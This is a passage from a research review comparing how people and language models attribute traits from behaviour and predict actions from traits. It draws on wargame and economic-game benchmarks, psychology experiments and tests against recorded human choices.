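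No such rerun appears to exist in English or Chinese. *WARBENCH* (2026), a later benchmark for military decisions, mentions WGSR-Bench in its review of earlier work as a test of situation awareness, opponent modelling and plan generation. It focuses on whether models respect legal and ethical limits in war and does not compare attribution with prediction.

*GENSTRAT*, a newer test of strategy, generates new two-player card games with hidden information, so that models cannot have met the games in training. It describes each model's play along six dimensions, including opponent modelling and risk. The single score for opponent modelling can show that a model handles opponents badly, but not whether it misreads their traits or reads them correctly and then mispredicts their actions.

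The closest recent evidence from a wargame comes from *Playing the Adversary*, a report by NSI, a national-security institute at George Mason University. In its exercise, an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The system produced a coherent campaign of economic pressure and deniable operations that put realistic pressure on the human players. It was weaker at representing leaders' psychology and the volatile decisions that a particular personality produces. Playing a leader with a known character is close to action prediction, because the player has to predict the next move from the character, so this weakness resembles the low prediction scores of the 2025 models. However, the exercise covered only one scenario, did not count right and wrong answers, and had no attribution task for comparison.

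## What experiments on people show about the two tasks

A human baseline is people's score on the questions given to a model, and researchers need to know what that score measures to use it. Psychologists who study trait attribution and action prediction have sometimes measured how readily people make an inference unprompted, and sometimes how well people's answers agree with other people's. They have only rarely measured whether a prediction matched what someone went on to do. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

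The distinction matters because the best-known finding on the two tasks seems to contradict the wargame benchmark. In memory experiments, people infer traits from behaviour much more readily than behaviour from traits, but general participants in the benchmark scored somewhat higher on predicting actions than on attributing traits.

### What memory errors reveal

Maass and colleagues (2001), in *Inferring traits from behaviors versus behaviors from traits*, named this difference the induction-deduction asymmetry. In two experiments, participants read descriptions of a person, half worded as traits and half as behaviours. They then tried to pick out what they had read from a longer list, which included new items that followed naturally from the descriptions.

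Mistakes on such a list can reveal what a reader inferred. Someone who reads that a woman expects to be obeyed may conclude unprompted that she is dominant, and later falsely remember seeing the word "dominant". In the 2001 experiments, people falsely remembered implied traits about four times as often as implied behaviours. Response times suggested that they inferred traits while reading, but inferred behaviours only when the memory test prompted them to.

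Maass, Cadinu and colleagues (2005), in *Converting Verbs into Adjectives*, repeated the test with 280 adults in Italy. Participants read a letter recommending someone for a senior job, which described the applicant with six traits and six behaviours. They then saw 18 pairs of a trait and its matching behaviour, and were asked to tick whatever they had read in exactly that form. They wrongly ticked the trait 53% of the time when the letter had given the behaviour, and the behaviour 25% of the time when it had given the trait. The effect size, eta squared, was 0.38, and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.14 large.

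Maass and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. They asked a separate group of 38 people to rate how strongly the behaviours implied the traits and the traits implied the behaviours, on a scale from −2 to +2. The averages were almost identical, at 1.80 and 1.77 respectively. Another 30 people memorised the traits or the behaviours as plain lists that didn't describe a person, and recognised both about equally well. Participants also showed no general preference for ticking adjectives, since they ticked traits and behaviours equally often among the pairs that were entirely new.

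This last check is weaker than the others. Participants ticked one item in nearly every pair that the letter had covered, so they usually remembered the characteristic and had forgotten only its wording. Some may then have guessed that the letter had used the adjective. Few participants ticked an item in a pair the letter had not covered, but this does not rule out such guesses, because those pairs gave them no characteristic to remember. Even so, guessing the adjective would show that people find it natural to think of others in terms of traits.

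Many studies support the first half of the asymmetry, that people infer traits spontaneously. *Spontaneous Trait Inferences From Behavior* (Bott, Brockmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 86 publications, covering 13,630 participants, and found an average effect of 0.59 standard deviations, with larger effects in tests of long-term memory. As Maass and colleagues noted, far fewer studies have compared this with the reverse inference, from traits to behaviour.

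These findings don't conflict with the benchmark, because they concern how readily people make inferences, while the benchmark measures accuracy. When asked, the 38 raters judged the links equally strong in both directions. Maass and colleagues suggest that people infer behaviours from traits when explicitly asked to or when they need to predict what someone will do. Every prediction question in the wargame benchmark is an explicit request, so the language models' low prediction scores do not reproduce the human habit of inferring traits more readily than behaviours. To look for that habit in a model, a researcher could ask it to summarise a player's moves and check whether the summary mentions a trait even though the request didn't call for one.

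### How often and how quickly people infer traits

The memory experiments compare traits with behaviours but leave out the passing mental states between them. Malle and Holbrook (2012), in *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?*, compared four inferences from the same behaviours: whether the act was intentional, what the person wanted, what the person was thinking, and what the person's character was like. Participants read or watched 36 short episodes. After each episode, they saw a single word on the screen indicating one of the four inferences and pressed a key to say whether they had made it. In a later study, participants knew beforehand which inference to look for and stopped the video as soon as they could make it.

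| Inference | Made after reading a sentence (36 people) | Made after watching a video (40 people) | Average time before stopping the video (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 84% | 85% | 3.5 seconds |
| Desire | 82% | 89% | 3.6 seconds |
| Belief | 69% | 72% | 3.9 seconds |
| Personality | 46% | 42% | 4.6 seconds |

Personality came last on every measure. In other experiments too, traits were not the first thing people inferred from an action. In *Spontaneous Goal Inferences are often Inferred Faster than Spontaneous Trait Inferences*, participants took a memory test with varying time limits. They showed signs of having inferred goals even when they had only 350 milliseconds to respond. Signs of inferred traits appeared only without a deadline, and only when the behaviour also implied a goal. Kruse (2022), in *Spontaneous State Inferences*, used similar memory tests and found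 that people infer passing mental states at least as much as traits.

How often people infer a trait also depends heavily on the behaviour. Malle and Holbrook took 12 of their episodes from earlier research that had chosen them for suggesting a trait. In the first study, participants inferred personality from 70% of these, but from only 36% of the everyday behaviours not selected to suggest a trait or a goal. The sentences in the recommendation letters also strongly suggested traits, since raters had found them highly typical of people with the matching trait. People's readiness to infer traits in the memory experiments therefore comes partly from the choice of sentences. A single attack in a wargame is closer to an everyday behaviour, because it shows more clearly what the player wants to capture than what the player is like.

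These results again measure readiness. Malle and Holbrook had no independent information about the personalities of the people in the episodes, so they could not check whether participants had judged them correctly.

### Some traits bind behaviour more than others

When researchers do ask people to predict behaviour from a trait, the answers depend on whether the trait is good or bad. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017) asked 48 Italian students questions such as how likely an honest person is to behave dishonestly and how likely a dishonest person is to behave honestly. Across 15 moral traits, the students thought it more likely that a good person would behave badly than that a bad person would behave well, by about 6 percentage points on average (0.37 standard deviations). The difference was smaller, at 0.23 standard deviations,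 when another 88 participants judged concrete acts, such as a sincere person leaving something out or an insincere person telling the truth. Among 221 Americans and Italians, it was 3 percentage points (0.16 standard deviations).

A further study, with 52 students, produced the largest effect (0.70), but its measure does not test the asymmetry. Write *a* for how often fair people act unfairly, *b* for how often unfair people act fairly, and *h* for the share of people who are fair. Rusconi and colleagues compared *a* with the overall rate of unfair acts and *b* with the overall rate of fair acts, and subtracted the second gap from the first. Because they calculated the overall rates from *a*, *b* and *h*, the result simplifies to

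index = (1 − 2h) × |1 − a − b|.

This is positive whenever participants think that fewer than half of all people are fair, whether *a* or *b* is larger. The participants did think so, which is enough to explain the result. The case for the asymmetry therefore depends on the other three studies, which found small effects in the same direction.

The asymmetry also seems to reverse for extreme traits. Rusconi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. Kim (2023), in *Exploring the Structure, Dynamics, and Developmental Trajectory of Person Models*, gives the usual reasoning: moral behaviour can pay off for anyone, whatever their character, whereas people of good character seldom do wrong. Describing someone as "scrupulously fair" rather than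 "fair" may therefore change which exceptions people expect.

Such expectations should also affect attribution if people use one forward model for both tasks. An observer might think that fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 20% of the time. A fair act is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as probable from a fair person as from an unfair one, while an unfair act is only about 0.8/0.3 = 2.7 times as probable from an unfair person as from a fair one, so this observer should learn more from the fair act. But Kim notes that in moral matters, adults generally change their minds more after bad behaviour than after good. These findings may not conflict, since Rusconi and colleagues cite an experiment in which bad acts outweighed good ones when both were extreme, but not when both were moderate. Settling this would require asking the same people for both kinds of judgement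 about the same acts.

### How well a trait predicts a single act

Fair people may not behave as others expect them to. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well traits predict behaviour, and *Exploring the Generalization Process from Past Behavior to Predicting Future Behavior* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2015) summarises the evidence on both sides. Across different situations, traits correlate with behaviour at only about 0.30. The correlation is higher when the new situation resembles the one in which the person showed the trait, and traits describe people's behaviour well in the aggregate.

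A correlation of 0.30 helps little with a single prediction. If half of all people have the trait and half perform the act, someone who predicts that people with the trait will perform it and the rest won't will be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prediction was easier in the attack game described earlier, where attack rates of 70% and 30% amount to a correlation of 0.40.

Averages behave differently. If each act has a correlation of *r* with the trait, and the acts are otherwise independent of one another, the average of *n* acts has a correlation with the trait of

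r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²).

With *r* at 0.30, this comes to 0.58 for five acts, 0.71 for ten and 0.84 for twenty-five. Critics and defenders of traits can therefore both be right, because the same trait can be a poor guide to a single act and a good guide to how someone behaves over a year.

A narrower description can also predict behaviour better than a broad one. *Deduction from If-Then Personality Signatures* (Bonnefon, 2010) discusses "personality signatures", rules about how a given person acts in particular situations. One example is a student who is friendly to professors and unfriendly to fellow students. "Flatters her superiors" predicts her behaviour towards both groups, while neither "friendly" nor "unfriendly" predicts it well.

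Bonnefon tested how people apply such rules in three experiments with 256, 318 and 298 participants. He presented arguments such as "If Alice steals something, she feels very badly", then said that Alice steals something and asked whether it was correct to conclude that she feels bad. The conclusion follows by logic alone, but people who scored higher on a fairness questionnaire leaned more towards conclusions that suited a fair person. The same happened with cheerfulness and self-control. The correlations were small, between 0.12 and 0.15. They suggest that people consult their own dispositions even when they have an explicit rule about someone else's, which is a mild form of the empathy that Premack and Woodruff described.

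### From one act to the next

Predicting someone's future behaviour from their past behaviour requires both inferences, and children seem to manage each one separately before they can combine them. *Children's Understanding of Traits as Causal Mechanisms Based on Desires*, by Yuill and Pearson, reports experiments with adults and children aged four to seven, in which children from the age of five expected people with different traits to feel differently about the same event. *Selective Cooperation in Early Childhood* describes earlier research in which preschoolers showed an understanding of traits only when researchers tested one inference at a time, for instance by stating the trait and asking for the behaviour. Children could predict future behaviour from past behaviour only at a much later age, although they seem to manage it sooner for simple abilities such as strength. Success on each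 task separately therefore doesn't prove that a person or a model can combine them.

Harris and colleagues tested adults on both tasks together, using real choices with money at stake. First, 60 "employees" decided how much of a $10 fee to give to each of 60 charities. Each employee also chose whether to keep $30 or return half of it to an investor who had trusted them with $10, and 40 of the 60 returned half. A second group of 30 "employers" then saw each employee's donation record, a photograph, and a record from an unrelated time-estimation task, and decided whether to invest.

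The donation record correlated only weakly with returning the money (0.19), and the correlation did not differ significantly from zero. With only 60 employees, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4, so the result is compatible with the usual 0.30.

Employers nevertheless appeared to rely on the donation record. Averaged over the investment game and a second game about guessing the number of rocks in a jar, 79% of their decisions agreed with a rule of backing only employees who had given at least 20%. This figure overstates their reliance, because the average donation was 7% and most employees fell below the cut-off, so an employer who never invested would also have agreed with the rule most of the time. Someone who ignored the records and expected every employee to return the money would have been right in 67% of cases.

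The employers may not have thought about traits either. In a second study, Harris and colleagues also asked 30 new employers what people normally give. They conclude that these estimates explained investment decisions better than judgements of the employees' warmth did. An employer can notice that someone gave less than most people would and refuse to invest, without forming any view of that person's character.

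### What a fair human comparison needs

People and models must answer the same items, in the same format and with the same instructions. Researchers must also report how many people took part and what they knew about the game. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a model falls short of ordinary social understanding or of professional training.

The correct answers should come from something other than human opinion. Harris and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment for this reason. Participants seemed to predict behaviour well from traits, but the people described were fictitious, so the "correct" prediction was only the one the researchers had chosen. A model scored this way gains points for sharing people's mistakes, including assuming that others are more rational than they really are, and loses points for avoiding them.

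Harris and colleagues recorded the behaviour first and asked for predictions afterwards. This solves the problem but makes the scores look much worse. In the example above, where the correlation is 0.30, someone who knows only the trait can expect to be right at most 65% of the time. A model that scored 65% would be using the trait as well as possible, but it would seem far behind the people who scored above 80 on the wargame's prediction questions.

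## Tests against choices people really made

Liu and colleagues also compared predictions with recorded behaviour, on a much larger scale than Harris and colleagues. In one experiment, language models predicted which of two gambles people would choose. In the other, they inferred what a person liked from their choices. The models were Llama-3 in two sizes, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, all released by May 2024 and several generations old by December 2026.

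### Predicting which gamble people choose

The gambles came from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems, of which Liu and colleagues used 9,831. At least 15 people answered each problem five times, and the dataset records how often they chose each gamble. A classic rule of rational choice is to take the option with the higher expected value, found by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone following the rule would choose it over a certain $5.

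The table shows how closely the models' predictions matched both this rule and people's choices. Claude 3 Opus answered only with chain-of-thought.

| Model | Correlation with expected value, with chain-of-thought | Correlation with people's choices, with chain-of-thought | Correlation with people's choices, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
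| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

People's own choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48, so GPT-4o predicted that people would be far more rational than they were. Liu and colleagues also report average squared errors. If each prediction and each choice is coded as 0 or 1, the error is the share of problems on which the two disagree. By this measure, GPT-4o predicted the option with the higher expected value on about 97% of problems, while most people chose it on only about 74%.

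These figures are consistent only if the expected-value rule's 0.48 is a correlation with the majority's choice on each problem. GPT-4o's 0.61 seems to use the exact proportion of people who chose each gamble. Replacing proportions with majorities usually weakens a correlation, by about a fifth if the proportions follow a bell curve. The expected-value rule would therefore probably correlate at about 0.6 with the exact proportions, so GPT-4o predicted people's choices about as well as a one-line program that picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

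Other models have predicted people's choices on these problems more accurately. Liu and colleagues note that simple machine-learning models had already predicted them well, and that Binz and Schulz reached similar accuracy by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on the recorded choices.

Without chain-of-thought, the predictions were not very rational or very humanlike. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. According to the best-fitting theory, GPT-4-Turbo usually used the probabilities as stated, but in a minority of cases it ignored them and treated a 1% chance and a 99% chance as equal.

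GPT-4o also chose for itself much as it predicted for others. When the prompt asked which gamble "you" would choose, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.93. This looks like what Premack and Woodruff called empathy. They proposed checking for it by changing who is being observed, and Liu and colleagues ran a version of that check. Describing the chooser as a man or a woman of various ages made almost no difference, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.97. Describing the chooser as a monkey lowered the correlation to 0.87, so GPT-4o could predict less rational behaviour. The predictions for a monkey also matched people's real choices better (0.63) than the predictions for people did (0.53 to 0.55).

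Two details of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast between people and models. The prompt described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages the models to calculate expected values. It also included the rule that people received 10% of their winnings as a bonus and lost nothing if the result was negative. Under that rule, it can be sensible to choose the option with the lower expected value. A gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $16 has an expected value of −$2 but an expected bonus of 60 cents, while a certain $1 brings a bonus of 10 cents. Someone who wanted the larger expected bonus would take the gamble, which is a mistake if choices are judged by expected value.

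Even so, people depart from the rule in well-known ways that the bonus does not explain. They tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and the pattern reverses for losses. Many people would therefore take the certain $5 over the 50% chance of $12. If 65% do, a model that calculates the expected values and predicts that everyone will gamble is wrong about those 65%. Its squared error on the proportion who gamble is (1.00 − 0.35)², or 0.42, whereas an uninformed guess of 50% would have an error of only 0.02.

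### Inferring preferences from choices

To test the opposite direction, from choices to preferences, Liu and colleagues adapted a task that Jern, Lucas and Kemp published in 2017. An observer sees which bag of sweets someone chose and judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular kind, such as black sweets. Taking a single black sweet over a bag of four others is strong evidence, while taking the only bag on offer is no evidence. In the original experiment, people ranked 47 such choices from weakest to strongest evidence. A second version used electric shocks instead of sweets. In that version, choosing one shock over two is weak evidence of a liking for that shock, because nearly everyone would do the same.

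The models compared all 1,081 pairs of choices, and Liu and colleagues turned the results into a ranking. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

GPT-4o's immediate answers about sweets followed how improbable each choice was (0.77) more closely than they followed people's judgements, which suggests that the model may have used improbability as a shortcut. This shortcut can fail when a person picks one of four bags that each contain a black sweet and one other, because the choice is fairly improbable but reveals nothing about whether the person likes black sweets.

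People's rankings for sweets almost exactly matched those of an ideal observer that assumes choosers are noisily rational and applies Bayes' rule (a correlation of 0.98). The match was looser for shocks, where GPT-4o agreed more with people (0.87) than with the best version of the ideal observer (0.74). When people departed from the ideal inference, GPT-4o tended to as well. The original study might have been in GPT-4o's training data, but Liu and colleagues reworded the task and shuffled its details, which makes simple recall unlikely.

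### One assumption, two answer keys

The language models in the wargame benchmark also inferred well and predicted badly, but Liu and colleagues scored predictions against what people did and inferences against what other people thought. A mistaken belief that the models share with people would therefore lower the prediction score and raise the inference score.

In the choice between $5 and the gamble, suppose half of all people are cautious. Cautious people take the certain $5 with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.5, which gives the overall rate of 65%. An observer wrongly believes that people who aren't cautious nearly always follow expected value and take the $5 with probability only 0.1. This observer expects 55% of people to gamble, when only 35% do. When someone takes the $5, the observer also calculates the chance that the person is cautious as 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1),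 or 89%, when the correct figure is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%. Both errors come from the same faulty forward model. But if the test's answer key comes from people who share the observer's belief, it also gives 89%, and the observer's inference is marked correct.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are more rational than they really are, both when predicting choices and when inferring preferences from them. The inference test supports only part of this. The models had to rank choices by how strongly each showed a preference, and observers who disagree about how rational people are can still produce the same ranking. For example, choosing a black sweet over two others is better evidence of liking it than choosing it over one other, whether the observer thinks people pick what they prefer 95% of the time or 65%. The test also can't show whether the inferences were true,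 because nobody measured what the choosers liked. The evidence that people are less rational than others suppose comes from choices between gambles rather than sweets.

People might have done no better than the models at predicting choices in the gambles. Liu and colleagues did not collect human forecasts, but they cite a 2006 experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich that gives reason to expect the same mistake from people. Participants underestimated how much others would avoid risk where most people avoid it, and how much they would seek risk where most people seek it, so the forecasts were closer to expected value than the actual choices were.

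This makes it hard to explain the wargame result in the same way. If the benchmark's writers decided which answers were correct in both tasks, sharing people's assumptions would have helped the models in both. If the correct predictions were the players' real moves, a shared mistake should have hurt the human participants too, but even those without training scored above 80. The prediction tasks also differ in that the wargame question stated the opponent's trait, while the gambling problems described nobody in particular and so tested knowledge of how people choose in general. A model could fail the gambling problems and still be able to work out what a cautious person would do.

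### Following one player from game to game

A test can check whether an observer understands a particular person by showing that person's choices in several situations and then asking the observer to predict their choice in a new one. Van Baar and colleagues (2021) built such a test for human observers, the Social Prediction Game, and used it in four studies with 501 participants.

The observer watches one player through 16 rounds, each against a new, anonymous opponent. In every round, both sides choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 10 points, and if both defect, each gets 5. If only one defects, the defector gets T points (the "temptation") and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). T and S change from round to round. In each round, the observer predicts the player's choice and then sees it.

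The players were programs, but two of them followed strategies that earlier research had found in people, each in about a fifth of them. The greedy player aims for the highest possible payoff, so it cooperates when T is below 10 and defects when T is above 10. The risk-averse player avoids the worst payoff, so it cooperates when S is above 5 and defects when S is below 5.

| Game | T | S | Greedy player | Risk-averse player |
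|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | Below 10 | Above 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Snowdrift game | Above 10 | Above 5 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Stag hunt | Below 10 | Below 5 | Cooperates | Defects |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 10 | Below 5 | Defects | Defects |

Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction* describes a greedy player whose behaviour changes between the stag hunt and the snowdrift game while its motive stays the same. Each player cooperates in exactly half of the rounds, so a table of past frequencies, the shortcut behind fictitious play, doesn't help predict the next choice. An observer could still learn a rule about the numbers, such as "defects when T is above 10", without thinking about greed. To check for this, the researchers added two players who did the opposite of the greedy and risk-averse ones. Their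 rules were just as simple, but their motives made no human sense. In one study, 150 people predicted the greedy and risk-averse players correctly 72% of the time and the two reversed players only 47% of the time, so they were relying on expectations about what people want.

The Inspection Game then tests whether the observer can apply this understanding in a new setting. The observer now employs the same player, who chooses whether to work or shirk. Working earns money for the employer but takes effort. The employee receives a wage unless the employer pays for an inspection and catches them shirking. A greedy employee shirks, because an undetected shirker earns the most, while a risk-averse employee works. Inspecting is worthwhile when it costs less than the wage multiplied by the chance that the employee is shirking, so the employer should be willing to pay more to inspect the greedy player.

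People paid more to inspect the greedy employee ($20.10 on average) than the risk-averse one ($15.11), although they got no feedback during this game. Their understanding carried over only partly, since they estimated a 41% chance that the greedy employee would work and a 55% chance that the risk-averse one would, when the true figures were 0% and 100%.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent open and closed language models on both games. In the Social Prediction Game, the best models came close to human accuracy in predicting players with human motives, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and they did not pick up the statistical patterns in a player's actions. In the Inspection Game, unlike people, they did not infer the player's motive or work out what it implied in the new setting.

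Here the models predicted actions about as well as people but failed at attribution, which is roughly the opposite of the wargame result. The scoring of the Social Prediction Game suggests how a model could do both. An observer who expects greed from everyone and never learns would be right in every round with the greedy player and in half of the rounds with the risk-averse one, or 75% overall. The 150 people averaged 72%, with 87% for the greedy player and 56% for the risk-averse one. A fixed assumption about human motives is therefore enough to match people on these two players, and it would produce the flat scores that Shrestha and colleagues found. It would also resemble GPT-4o's treatment of gambles, in which it applied one rule to everybody.

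The models' separate scores for each player would show whether they did this. An observer who always expects greed stays at 50% with the risk-averse player, and scores 0% with the reversed greedy player and 50% with the other reversed player.

Shrestha and colleagues' suggestion that language models may lack reasoning capabilities is too broad for the two games to support. A model that inspects both employees equally may have failed to infer greed from the earlier rounds, or it may have inferred greed but failed to predict that a greedy employee will shirk. Telling the model that the employee is greedy would distinguish between these failures. If the model then pays for more inspections, it was missing only the inference.

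### Newer and fine-tuned models

Training models to reason has probably not stopped them from assuming that people are rational. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. None of the leading models' choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Ge and colleagues also found that open models trained in mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to expected value than versions without that training. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models make more rational choices when they think before answering.

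These are the models' own choices, so they bear on predicting people only if newer models, like GPT-4o, expect others to choose as they do. But reasoning has not much improved forecasts of other kinds of behaviour either. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted where users would click on a screen, and turning on its reasoning raised its agreement with the real ranking of clicks only from 0.27 to 0.30. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger and newer models were not consistently better at simulating how people protect their data, and that extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.

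*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing 20 models on records of people playing economic games. In one task, a history-based forecast, the model is given a person's earlier rounds and predicts the next one. In another, it is given the person's choices in other games and predicts their first move in a new one, much as the Inspection Game requires. The table gives the average error for some of the models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

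| Model | Next round of the same game | First round of a new game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1 | 26.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.7 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| Centaur-70B | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Socrates-Qwen-14B-DPO | 20.5 | 24.8 |

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, made the best forecasts of the next round. OpenAI's models got worse at this task from one version to the next, but slightly better at predicting a new game. All the models in the table are within five points of one another on the new game, including Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Without forecasts from people, or an estimate of how predictable the players were, nobody can tell whether 25 points is poor or close to the best possible. Huang and colleagues also tested what they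 call trait inference, but those questions start from a person's age, sex or personality scores, so they do not test whether models can infer traits from behaviour.

In another of their tasks, the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of one another, they would all choose 0. Real groups usually choose higher numbers, so a player who expects perfect reasoning and chooses 0 tends to lose. Against recorded human play, GPT-4.1 won 17% of its sessions, the joint best result, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. Overestimating the other players' reasoning could explain the newer model's lower score, though Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

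Fine-tuning on human behaviour has had mixed effects. Centaur-70B, trained on psychology experiments, had larger errors than most general models on both tasks, while one version of Socrates, trained on social-science surveys, had the smallest error on the new game. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on about 650,000 examples that did not overlap with the test. This taught the models far more about people in general than about how to tell one person from another. The match between the overall spread of predictions and the spread of human behaviour improved by 46% to 63%, while predictions for individuals improved by 4% to 12%.

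The two goals, simulating a population and predicting an individual, also conflict to some extent. The leading general models' predictions varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's behaviour did, compared with 93% for Centaur. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure to capture human diversity, which it is for simulating a population but not necessarily for predicting an individual. Good forecasts vary less than behaviour because they leave out the variation that nobody can predict. In the attack game described earlier, for example, a perfect observer predicts "attack" for every risk-seeker, although risk-seekers hold in 30% of rounds.

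A different approach uses language models to analyse the options and a separate model to predict the choice. In *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas* (2025), language models read descriptions of real-life dilemmas and listed what was at stake in each option. Established decision models from psychology then used those lists to predict which option people would choose. Their predictions were accurate, and better than those of models that worked from the unstructured text.

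## Predicting choices from a stated profile

The prediction questions in the wargame benchmark stated the opponent's traits and asked for the next move. Other researchers have described people to language models with a single word, such as "selfish", or with answers to hundreds of survey questions, and compared the models' responses with what people did. Most of these experiments don't require models to infer traits from actions, so they show more directly how well models predict actions from a description.

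### Predicting a person and playing one

Researchers either prompt a model to predict what a described person would choose or have it role-play that person and make the choice. A player facing an opponent needs prediction, but role-play is common in research because social scientists hope to use models as simulated participants.

Even a model that represents exactly how traits lead to actions should respond differently when asked to predict a player's move than when asked to role-play the player. For a risk-seeker in the attack game described earlier, always predicting "attack" is right in 70% of rounds. A model that role-plays this player accurately also holds in 30% of rounds, but it chooses those rounds independently of the real player, so their moves match only 58% of the time. Scoring role-play move by move therefore understates how accurately a model represents the player.

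Role-play also mixes the described character with the model's own habits. A model that plays cautiously by default may remain too cautious when playing a gambler. The same error can occur in prediction if the model gives the choice it would make itself, but a prompt about someone else at least makes the difference between that person and the model explicit.

### One-word characters

Early models had trouble acting on some very simple descriptions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, used the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has to accept. They told three OpenAI models to care most about equality, their own income, the other player's income (altruism) or the two players' combined income. Each model then chose between two divisions, one of which better matched the assigned preference.

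All three models chose correctly every time for equality and self-interest, the most common preferences among people. GPT-3 was right 40% of the time for combined income and only once in 30 attempts for altruism. Guessing would have given about 15 correct answers in those 30 attempts, so GPT-3 was systematically choosing the wrong division. GPT-3.5 scored 97% for combined income and 80% for altruism, and GPT-4 scored 97% and 100%, so the weakness had almost disappeared by 2023. The task was also easier than predicting an opponent, because a model told to maximise the other player's income only has to compare two numbers, while a model told that a player "likes risk" must first work out which moves are risky.

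A harder question is how strongly a trait should affect behaviour. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play a trust game as selfish players, as unselfish players and with no assigned character. The sender and receiver each start with 12 points, and the sender sends 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to the receiver. The points sent are tripled, and the receiver returns as many as they like. Ou and colleagues compared the models with 82 women from an earlier experiment. They classed women who had given away less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game as selfish, and those who had given at least 15 as unselfish.

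The table shows the share of available points that each group sent and returned when the game lasted one round.

| Player | Sent, selfish / unselfish | Returned, selfish / unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% / 66% | 18% / 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% / 73% | 7% / 50% |
| Claude | 20% / 87% | 0% / 38% |
| Bard | about 49% / 66% | 17% / 37% |

Selfish and unselfish people returned almost the same share, but the models returned far more in the unselfish role than in the selfish one. As senders, ChatGPT-4 and Claude also exaggerated the difference, while Bard matched people closely.

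Part of this exaggeration comes from the wording. Someone who gave away little in one game may not be selfish in general, and nobody had called these women selfish. A prompt that gives only the word "selfish" suggests a stronger disposition. The experiment shows that a one-word label is a poor substitute for a measured trait, but it does not show how a model would have used the measurement itself. The models tested also date from the winter of 2023–24.

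### Social value orientation in a game of taking turns

Social value orientation (SVO) is how much weight a person gives to other people's gains compared with their own. A standard test has six questions, each with nine ways of dividing points between oneself and someone else. The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan[(average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50)].

Someone who keeps an average of 90 points and gives 56 has a score of about 9°, which counts as individualistic. Someone who keeps an average of 80 and gives 73 has a score of about 37°, which counts as prosocial.

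In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave such profiles to eight models playing the Centipede Game. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. The first player can take 30 points and leave 10. If the first player passes, the second can take 60 and leave 20, and so on until the sixth decision, when the second player can take 180 and leave 60. If the second player passes then, both get nothing in one version ("zero-end") and 140 each in the other ("fair-end"). In both versions, purely self-interested players would end the game at the first decision. The last player earns more by taking than by passing, so the player before should take first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier decision.

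The profiles came from participants in an earlier experiment with these games. Each prompt listed the six questions with the person's choices, then gave the SVO score and its label. One version told the model to act on these preferences as a participant, and the other asked it to predict what the participant would do. Saponara and colleagues weighted the answers for 56 profiles by how common each profile was, and compared the combined result with the behaviour of 164 people in the zero-end game and 162 in the fair-end game.

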